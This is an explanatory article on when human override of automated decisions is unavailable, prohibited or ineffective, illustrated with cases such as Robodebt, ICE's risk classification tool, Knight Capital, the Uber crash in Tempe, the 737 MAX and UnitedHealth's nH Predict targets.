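# Human override of automated decisions: when it is unavailable, prohibited or ineffective

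## What a human override is and what it needs in order to work

A human override is a person's act that replaces or blocks an automated decision before it takes effect. A loan officer overrides the scoring software when she lends to an applicant it rejected, and a caseworker overrides a computer when he stops a benefit cut it had scheduled for the next morning. Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use automated systems to sort or decide cases, and they often defend the practice by saying that a person can step in. This defence is valid only under certain conditions, and a system can appear well supervised without meeting most of them.

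### Decisions, recommendations and the last chance to change them

At a hypothetical health insurer, software reads incoming claims and sends 100 proposed denials every working day to one reviewer, the person who stands between a system's output and its effect. The software produces automated decisions if the denial letters go out unless she stops them, because its outputs then take effect by themselves. It produces recommendations if no letter goes out until she signs it.

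In practice, there can be little difference between a system that recommends and one that decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". One of the paper's examples is a tool that Durham's police force in England deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. Override therefore includes rejecting a recommendation as well as halting a decision.

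The point of decision is the last moment at which the outcome can still change before it affects anyone. Whether a review happens before the outcome takes effect matters more than how much time has passed. Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a periodic batch review can still correct each output if the organisation holds the outputs until then, whereas a review of yesterday's decisions can only improve later ones.

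Several related actions are easy to confuse with an override. An appeal challenges a decision after it has taken effect, and the person affected usually has to start it. A patient who wins an appeal may have gone weeks without treatment, and an insurer with an excellent appeals office may still have nobody who could have prevented the error. A veto is the narrowest kind of override, since it blocks the output without replacing it. Escalation passes the case to a superior and changes nothing until the superior acts. A shutdown stops the whole system, including its correct outputs, so it is a poor remedy for one bad denial. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as listing disregarding or overriding an output separately from stopping the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also has separate entries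 for escalation, appeals and the authority to "stop the line".

### In the loop and on the loop

The two most common phrases in this field describe what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the claims reviewer is off sick and has no stand-in, 100 claims go unanswered in the first arrangement, while the system sends out 100 refusals in the second.

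Baum and Laux use "gate" for a person who must approve an action before it happens and "switch" for a person who can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. They place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. This is one more increment of machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux think it is a change in kind, because the result no longer requires a person to act. Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That arrangement scales well but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "sees individual harm late", so it offers no override of a single case.

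The usage of "in the loop" is not settled. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would call "on the loop". They don't require the person to be effective, because the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the metaphor. They point out that a robot's control loop carries instructions back to where the information came from, while a decision system has no such return path, and that the phrase lets vendors suggest safety without describing any. The second point is surely right, because "in the loop" gives a person's position in a process without indicating whether anything she does there has an effect. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 100 times without opening a file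 is in the loop, but her work is nominal review, meaning sign-off by a person who has not examined the case.

### Why organisations want a person there at all

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons to involve a person in an automated decision. The first is correction, which includes the obvious task of catching errors, as well as correcting bias and attending to individual circumstances, as when an output follows the rule but is wrong for the patient. A person may also give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those it affects, carry the liability, slow the process down, take over in an emergency, connect the system to its users, serve as proof that somebody did something, or keep a job. Serving one of these purposes may not serve the others. A reviewer can carry the liability without ever changing an output, so an organisation may get what it wanted from the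 reviewer without any benefit to patients.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly exact standard for the corrective purpose. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of the resulting harms, regardless of the number of overseers or signatures.

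The framework distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways of meeting the standard. In handover, a person takes over where the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the claims software cannot classify a file. In error detection, the reviewer spots a wrong denial and decides whether to override it. In synergy, she must also leave correct denials in place, so that she and the software together do better than either would alone. Human oversight does not excuse a bad system, and the EDPS checklist advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production until its owner has fixed it.

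### Seven conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Their account is about the individual overseer. To trace a fault in an organisation, it helps to divide these conditions further and list them in the order they arise as a case is handled.

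1. A person is there before the effect. If the letters leave at noon and the reviewer starts at one, she is reading history. Some processes are too fast for anyone: Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency braking, where a human can adjust the trigger settings in advance and can do nothing in the moment.

2. A control exists that changes the outcome. The reviewer's screen needs a command that turns a denial into an approval. A comment box will not do, and neither will a button with nothing behind it. Sterz and colleagues call such things "pseudo-options" and mention malfunctioning stop buttons.

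3. Nothing later cancels the change. Say she approves a claim at three o'clock, and overnight a payment program reads the original score and denies the claim again. The log shows an override and the patient gets a refusal. In the home-buying business of the US property company Zillow, the trouble likewise lay in a step after the human judgement.

4. The person has authority. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, describes override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Expertise is no replacement for it. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and according to the EDPS the regulator's own external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm applied. The reviewer must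 also know that she has the right, which is why the EDPS checklist wants it written into the job description.

5. Using that authority carries no penalty. The insurer may permit overrides and still mark the reviewer down for each one. Dismissal is the crude version, and staff pressure is part of the accusation against the US insurer UnitedHealth over its length-of-stay algorithm. Milder versions work too. If an override requires a written report and agreement requires nothing, Sterz and colleagues expect some people to let a doubtful output stand because they fear they could not explain the change well enough. The EDPS adds the fear that the machine will later turn out to have been right.

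6. The person has time, information and skill. An eight-hour day without a break gives the reviewer 4.8 minutes for each of her 100 files. If a proper reading takes fifteen minutes she can examine 32, and the other 68 get nominal review or none, which is the charge against another US insurer, Cigna, on a far larger scale. She also needs the medical record, the reason for the proposed denial, and enough clinical knowledge to judge both. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. This was a design workshop, so it is evidence about how such work feels more than about how many errors get through.

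7. The person overrides wrong outputs more readily than right ones. This is the condition that organisations most easily overlook, because a reviewer can fail it while looking busy and independent.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose 10 of the day's 100 denials are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 20 denials at random will, on average, overturn 2 wrong ones and 18 correct ones. A colleague also overrides 20, but overturns 8 wrong ones and 12 correct ones. Both have an override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes, of 20 per cent. But the first reviewer changes, on average, 20 per cent of both the wrong and the correct denials, while the second changes 80 per cent of the wrong ones and about 13 per cent of the correct ones.

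*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes how people detect errors using two terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person detects errors, and response bias is her tendency to report an error once she perceives some evidence of one. Telling her to "override more" changes her response bias but does not improve her sensitivity. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, impairs the search for evidence. It is most likely when the system is usually right, because it is then reasonable to pay attention to other things.

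Even the better reviewer leaves 14 mistakes (2 that she missed and 12 that she introduced), compared with 10 by the software alone. Whether she has improved matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly refusing treatment does more than one and a half times the harm of wrongly paying a claim, her 8 corrections outweigh her 12 needless payments. That is plausible in health insurance, but it is a judgement about harm that can't be settled with an accuracy score.

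### Three ways to fail, and what repairs them

An override is unavailable when there is no person to change the outcome before it takes effect, no working control to change it with, or no time to do so. It is prohibited when the reviewer could change the outcome but the organisation forbids or penalises doing so. It is ineffective when the reviewer is allowed to change the outcome but the errors that review is meant to catch still get through.

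| What is missing at the claims desk | Kind of failure | Repair | Does training the reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person before the letters leave | Unavailable | Hold the letters until someone has reviewed them | No |
| A control that changes the outcome | Unavailable | Build or mend the control | No |
| Protection from later reversal | Ineffective | Make her decision binding on later steps | No |
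| Authority | Prohibited | Change the rules | Only if she has the right and does not know it |
| Freedom from penalty | Prohibited | Change targets, bonuses and discipline | No |
| Time, information or skill | Ineffective | Fewer files, fuller files, instruction | With skill, yes |
| Telling wrong outputs from right | Ineffective | Practice on known errors, feedback, a better display | Often |

Two rows in the table required a choice about how to classify them. The table treats time as a case of having too little, which leaves a reviewer able to act but unable to judge. If the letter went out a second after the file reached her screen, she would have no chance to act, and the override would be unavailable. The other row is later reversal. Sterz and colleagues would class a setting that disregards the person's actions by default as a pseudo-option, along with the dead button. But the reviewer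 whose approval disappears overnight did examine the case and change the result. The fault occurs later in the process, so an inspection of her part of it would not find the problem.

These failures can look identical from outside. A day with no overrides might mean that the button is broken, that a manager has banned its use, that the reviewer had no time to read the cases, or that all 100 denials were sound. Each failure needs a very different remedy, and the wrong one can make things worse. For example, if an employer punishes overrides, training a reviewer to spot errors only makes her more aware of the mistakes she signs off on.

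Training is a tempting remedy because it requires no change to the system or the targets. Sterz and colleagues rate it highly because it could in principle support all four of their conditions, including causal power. Practice can teach an overseer new manoeuvres, but only if she has a control to practise on. They list intervention options, role conflicts and time pressure as separate factors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) goes further and treats what it calls "fictional human oversight" as a problem of organisational control as well as human psychology.

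Real systems often fail to meet several of these conditions at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers at the job centres had the authority to override the category. The EDPS reports that they also had excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidelines on when to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the job seeker. In some offices, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The override was therefore prohibited in some places and likely to be ineffective in many more. Even if the managers had lifted their ban, those advisers would still have lacked the time and information to use the override well.

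## When no override is available: no person, no control or no time

The Polish advisers could change the category on the screen, but under other arrangements nobody can intervene. An override is unavailable in a given case if even an attentive, competent reviewer with full permission to act could not have changed the outcome before it took effect. If such a reviewer could have changed it but the real one did not, the fault lies in permission, workload, training or attention.

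Human override can be unavailable for four reasons. There may be no person to intervene. If there is an operator, her options may not include the one the case needs, or she may see harm spreading and have no working way to stop it. She may also have too little time to notice the problem, decide what to do and let the control take effect. Official inquiries and court records contain a case of each failure, although three of the cases are less clear-cut than they first appear.

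### No person: Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" and that the results were inaccurate.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights. This assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the inquiry.

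Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work. In the other sixteen fortnights of the year she earns nothing, draws benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $400 (a simplified rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid $300 in each of the sixteen fortnights and owes $4,800. She actually owes nothing. Averaging overstates her income in some fortnights and understates it in others, but these errors don't cancel out because she drew benefit only in the fortnights where her income was overstated.

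Under the department's older practice, a mismatch between tax and benefit records led to an inquiry. An officer reviewed the file and could ask the employer for payroll records before anyone raised a debt. The online version of the scheme, introduced in 2016, shifted that work to recipients. If they did not answer the notice or no longer had their payslips, the debt could be based on the averaged figure.

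She had no authority over the decision. She might be called a person in the loop because she could change the result by entering better figures, but she could only try to disprove the decision, sometimes with evidence about wages from five years before. There was no reviewer with the authority to reject an average as too weak a basis for a debt. Appointing an officer to review the decisions would not have been enough if the department had told him to apply averaging too, since he would have produced the same debts by hand.

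Australia's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business (*Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to an overview by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The government kept the scheme until November 2019.

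### No option on the menu: the immigration risk tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to estimate the risk that people it arrests will abscond or endanger the public, and to recommend whether to detain or release them. The tool originally had four possible outputs: release on a promise to appear, release on bond, referral to a supervisor, and detention without bond. According to the plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a New York class action in which a federal court ruled in 2020, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

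The scoring also became harsher. In *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce*, the plaintiffs' lawyers (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) describe a scale on which 10 points put a person in the high-risk category. Before June 2017, an unlawful entry counted for 14 points only if it had happened after 2014. From June 2017, the tool appears to have given 14 points to everyone who had entered without inspection or on an unknown date.

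Officers could nevertheless release people. The regulations allowed it, and ICE told the court that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, report that ICE told supervisors during the national rollout that they could override the recommendation on the basis of local policy. ICE later modified the algorithm so that supervisors would override it less often. An expert for the plaintiffs counted what happened in the New York office:

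| Outcome | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Bond set, all cases | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Released, low-risk cases | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Bond set, low-risk cases | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

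The twelve low-risk people who got release or bond in the second period show that the option still existed, so the override was available on the strict test. The tool had stopped suggesting that officers might use that option. It would be entirely missing only if the system did not let officers enter a release at all.

It is hard to tell how much the missing recommendation contributed, because the plaintiffs said the office had adopted a blanket "no-release policy" at about the same time. ICE denied having one and pointed out that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved a conviction or a pending charge. Hellerstein replied that ICE had shown no marked change in such figures around 2017 that could explain such an abrupt fall. In a preliminary ruling that covers only New York, he found that the plaintiffs would likely prove the policy existed. If he was right, most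 of this case belongs under prohibited overrides.

The judge ordered the office to stop using practices stricter than those in place before June 2017. According to Belsher and colleagues, an ICE witness testified in November 2020 that the office had added a worksheet for recording reasons and was still consulting the altered tool. The parties settled in 2022. Yet the legal power to release people and the worksheet for explaining its use had little effect. The plaintiffs' lawyers later counted one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Newsday reports that the same judge then found that ICE had violated the settlement.

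### No working stop: Knight Capital

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, a computer system at the US stockbroker Knight Capital began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Power Peg was an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It had used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code on the eight servers in the firm's order router missed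 one, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing customers' orders with the old function, which was supposed to break each order into smaller ones and stop when they added up to the total. Without the counter, it kept sending them. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large volume of positions was building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

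Over the next 45 minutes, the technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started up on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million and paid another $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

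No person could have overridden these trades individually. The useful intervention was to halt the whole router, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for doing so and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Someone eventually stopped the router, so some means of doing so must have existed, but Knight lacked a stop that staff could use before they understood the cause. The same need arises with AI agents. Before the opening, an ideal reviewer who read the first email would have had 89 minutes to keep the router out of the market.

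### No time: the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

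| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "other" (an unknown object) and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
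| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 miles an hour |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not tell that she was walking across the road. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if braking at no more than about 0.7 g would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, yet Uber's design let five-sixths of the remaining time pass before alerting her.

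The car covered about 12 feet in the last 0.2 seconds before the collision. The NTSB calculated that it needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop from 44 miles an hour. An operator who depended on the alert therefore could not have prevented the collision, and an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late to stop the car.

But the operator did not need the alert, because she could have seen the woman through the windscreen. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. On the strict test, the override was available, but it failed because she was not watching. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its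 operators among the contributing factors.

The NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures, especially one that rarely fails. Only an operator who was already watching the road could have used the few seconds available to react. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

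### A switch without an explanation

Boeing's 737 MAX is harder to fit to the definition, because a pilot may have a working switch without knowing what the system behind it does. The aircraft's MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Two cockpit switches cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and the crew, who had a third pilot with them, used the switches and landed safely. The next day another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft but did not use the switches, and all 189 people on board died.

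The first crew had no better manual than the second, and their switches worked. So the override was available on the second flight but ineffective, and the first remedy is to tell pilots about the system. This classification depends on how much time there is. A person who does not know what is happening needs longer to decide, and if the delay uses up all the time left, the override is effectively unavailable.

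By March 2019 Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, but this did not fully solve the problem. When the same kind of malfunction occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that month, the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor but could not turn the stabiliser back by hand at the speed they were flying, and 157 people died. The switches could stop the software from moving the stabiliser any further but could not reverse its earlier movements, which left this crew much closer to having no working control.

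### Whether an appeal makes up for it

In the New York case, the government argued that detainees could ask an immigration judge to reconsider ICE's decision. According to the plaintiffs, detainees waited weeks or months for a meaningful hearing, and about 40 per cent then won release on bond. The judge may see evidence that the arresting officer never had, so that figure is an imperfect measure of how often ICE's decisions were wrong. Hellerstein rejected the government's argument because a later hearing does not remedy the harm people suffer while waiting for it.

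A successful appeal against a Robodebt notice could cancel one person's debt and leave the method in use for everybody else. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that "numerous" tribunal decisions struck down income averaging. The scheme still ran until 2019. A refund also does not undo the distress of receiving the demand. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the inquiry's description of people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

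An appeal can make up for a missing override only if it can restore the whole loss and the person affected manages to bring it. It may do so for a small overcharge that a company refunds within days, but it cannot give back a month spent in jail or undo a fatal collision.

### The argument from speed

Some systems have to act faster than people can. Automatic emergency braking would be useless if a person had to approve every stop. The best evidence comes from the Tempe crash. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying the woman's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, missing her in 17 of the simulations and hitting her at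 less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test on a closed course also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

When people cannot intervene in time, they can exercise their judgement earlier by setting limits that a machine then enforces. In 2010, US regulators adopted a rule requiring stockbrokers to have controls that block orders once a firm passes financial thresholds it has set in advance. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account in which its unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, its positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, which was too fast for any trader to react but not for a program. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this sort for some strategies of one trading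 group.

People can exercise judgement in advance by setting a system's limits, but that judgement can still be bad. Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause and the braking limit. They had some reason to worry about needless braking. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. But the engineers had failed to provide for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them. After the crash, Uber phased out the pause, kept Volvo's braking switched on, and allowed its own system to brake hard even when braking could only lessen the impact. A limit also treats every case within it alike, so it cannot replace an override for someone whose case is unusual.

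The argument that there is no time for human override also applies to only some systems. Robodebt pursued payments that were several years old, and ICE was deciding whether to hold people for weeks. Delaying a debt notice by a week, or a detention order by an hour while a supervisor read the file, would not have defeated the purpose of either. Checking each case depended on whether the government was willing to pay for more staff, not on how fast people can react.

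## When overriding is forbidden or punished: UnitedHealth's length-of-stay algorithm

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, has been accused of prohibiting staff from overriding an algorithm by penalising those who tried. The accusation is unusually well documented. Former employees say managers pressed them to end elderly patients' nursing-home care on the date the algorithm predicted. The company denies this, and a lawsuit over the algorithm has not yet come to trial.

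### Degrees of prohibition

An employer can be more or less open about prohibiting overrides. The table shows four degrees of prohibition for the hypothetical insurance reviewer who receives 100 proposed denials a day.

| Degree | What she can still do | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Express ban | Nothing, in the cases it covers | Written rules and instructions |
| Required approval that superiors routinely refuse | Ask | A count of requests and refusals |
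| Performance target | Override until her total reaches a limit | Appraisal forms |
| Discipline | Override and bear the consequences | Personnel files and former staff |

An explicit ban on overriding is the easiest to prove because staff must have been told about it. A performance target is harder to classify because an employee may override any particular denial and gets into trouble only if her overrides add up to a missed target. Discipline usually enforces a ban or a target, but it can also deter overrides without any stated rule once staff have seen a colleague punished.

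### What nH Predict does and who decides

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. As KFF Health News explains in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, the government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member regardless of how much care that person needs, so the insurer keeps more of the money when members leave nursing homes sooner. UnitedHealth's plans use the company naviHealth to manage their members' nursing home care. UnitedHealth's Optum division acquired naviHealth and its prediction tool, nH Predict, in a $2.5 billion deal in May 2020.

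Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their four articles for the health news outlet STAT, describe a naviHealth case manager using the tool. The case manager entered a broken shoulder as the diagnosis for a man in his 80s, added his heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, and answered questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon. The software compared him with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimated a 17-day stay. Its reports also estimate how much therapy patients will need and what help they will need after leaving. Several former employees found this information useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

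The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or because their insurance is poor. If insurers ended earlier patients' care too soon, predictions for later patients will tend to be too short. When the articles appeared, naviHealth had not published a study of the tool's accuracy.

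UnitedHealth set out its own account of who decides what in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), supported by sworn statements from naviHealth managers:

1. A case manager (the company's term is "care coordinator"), who is a nurse or therapist, chooses a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs nursing-home care. nH Predict helps to set the date, but the choice is hers.
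2. By that date she collects the patient's records from the nursing home.
3. She either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. Only a medical director may deny care.

About 1,500 case managers handle continuing stays. Some 122 medical directors take their referrals, along with those from another 460 staff who review admissions.

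In this system, overriding the algorithm means keeping a patient past the predicted date. UnitedHealth says a case manager can do this alone, but former case managers said they requested extensions and the company turned most of them down. On either account, a case manager cannot issue a denial, but pressure on her can still shorten a stay by leading her to refer a patient she would otherwise have approved or supported.

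### Refused requests and a ban

In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states noticed that physicians were ending payment for patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. In internal messages that Ross and Herman obtained, a supervisor conceded that the physician who kept rejecting the staff's recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Former employees also said that if they repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date, managers questioned whether they needed retraining.

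The complaints fit a pattern in which overrides require approval and superiors routinely refuse it, but nobody has published a count of requests and refusals. naviHealth said that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, a patients' organisation, cautioned that without the full details it was hard to tell whether such refusals broke Medicare's rules. If the physician was not reading the notes, the review was also nominal, a second fault that encouraging case managers to speak up would not have fixed.

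naviHealth used something closer to an express ban for patients who were seeking admission. Until November 2023, its rules barred frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home, even after a broken hip. Staff had to send these requests to a physician, and they had to do the same for patients with wounds and for those whose dementia affected their therapy. A current and a former employee said that the physicians almost always refused the nursing-home residents.

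The company disputed the phrase "almost always", but also said it did not know its own denial rates. It explained these cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise, and that it relaxed the rules after an internal review found that frontline staff could handle more of them. Even then, frontline staff could approve a permanent resident only if another algorithmic tool, InterQual, rated the person as meeting Medicare's criteria.

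### The arithmetic of 3 per cent and 1 per cent

The targets are the best documented in writing. In 2022, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth set case managers the goal of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the goal to less than 1 per cent. It measured the difference across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay up to 101 days in total.

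The case manager who entered the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients on the list. If the tool had predicted 17 days for each of them, the total would have been 459 days. A 1 per cent target would have allowed the 27 patients 4.59 extra days between them, and the 3 per cent target would have allowed 13.77.

One patient could use up either allowance. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate inquiry that nH Predict had projected a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. The insurer did not cover those days. The table shows what would happen if one of the 27 patients needed 16 extra days.

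| What happens to the 27 patients | Total days | Difference from prediction | Under 3%? | Under 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leave on the predicted day | 459 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Five stay one day longer | 464 | +1.1% | Yes | No |
| One stays 16 days longer | 475 | +3.5% | No | No |
| One stays 16 days longer and another returns to hospital after 5 days | 463 | +0.9% | Yes | Yes |

The last row depends on the 2023 document's inclusion of "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. A patient who returns to hospital after 5 days uses 12 fewer days than predicted, and another patient can use those days. The target is therefore more flexible than the figure alone suggests. But this also means that a relapse helps the case manager meet her target, and extending a stay to prevent a relapse makes the target harder to meet.

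The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the case manager in the last row would have missed the 3 per cent target while meeting the apparently stricter 2023 target. Even so, case managers did not find it easy to meet. An internal presentation showed a group of them meeting it early in the year and drifting above it in the summer.

The target is also harder to meet when it covers fewer patients. Suppose the tool is right on average, but the days individual patients need vary independently around its predictions with a standard deviation of 8 days. The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 times the square root of 27), while the allowance is less than 5 days. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the care needed would exceed the limit about 46 per cent of the time by chance alone. If the target covered the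 580 patients she might see in a year, she would still miss it about 30 per cent of the time.

For 1,500 such case managers, with 40,500 patients between them at a time, the risk would almost vanish because long and short stays would nearly cancel out. On these assumptions, 1 per cent is a sensible check on the overall accuracy of a company's predictions, but whether one case manager meets it depends largely on chance.

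### The company's reply

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps families and care providers plan for a patient's needs in the nursing home and afterwards. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". According to the company's 2026 court filing, medical directors make every decision to deny care by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on the tool. UnitedHealth Group also agreed to produce documents to show that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

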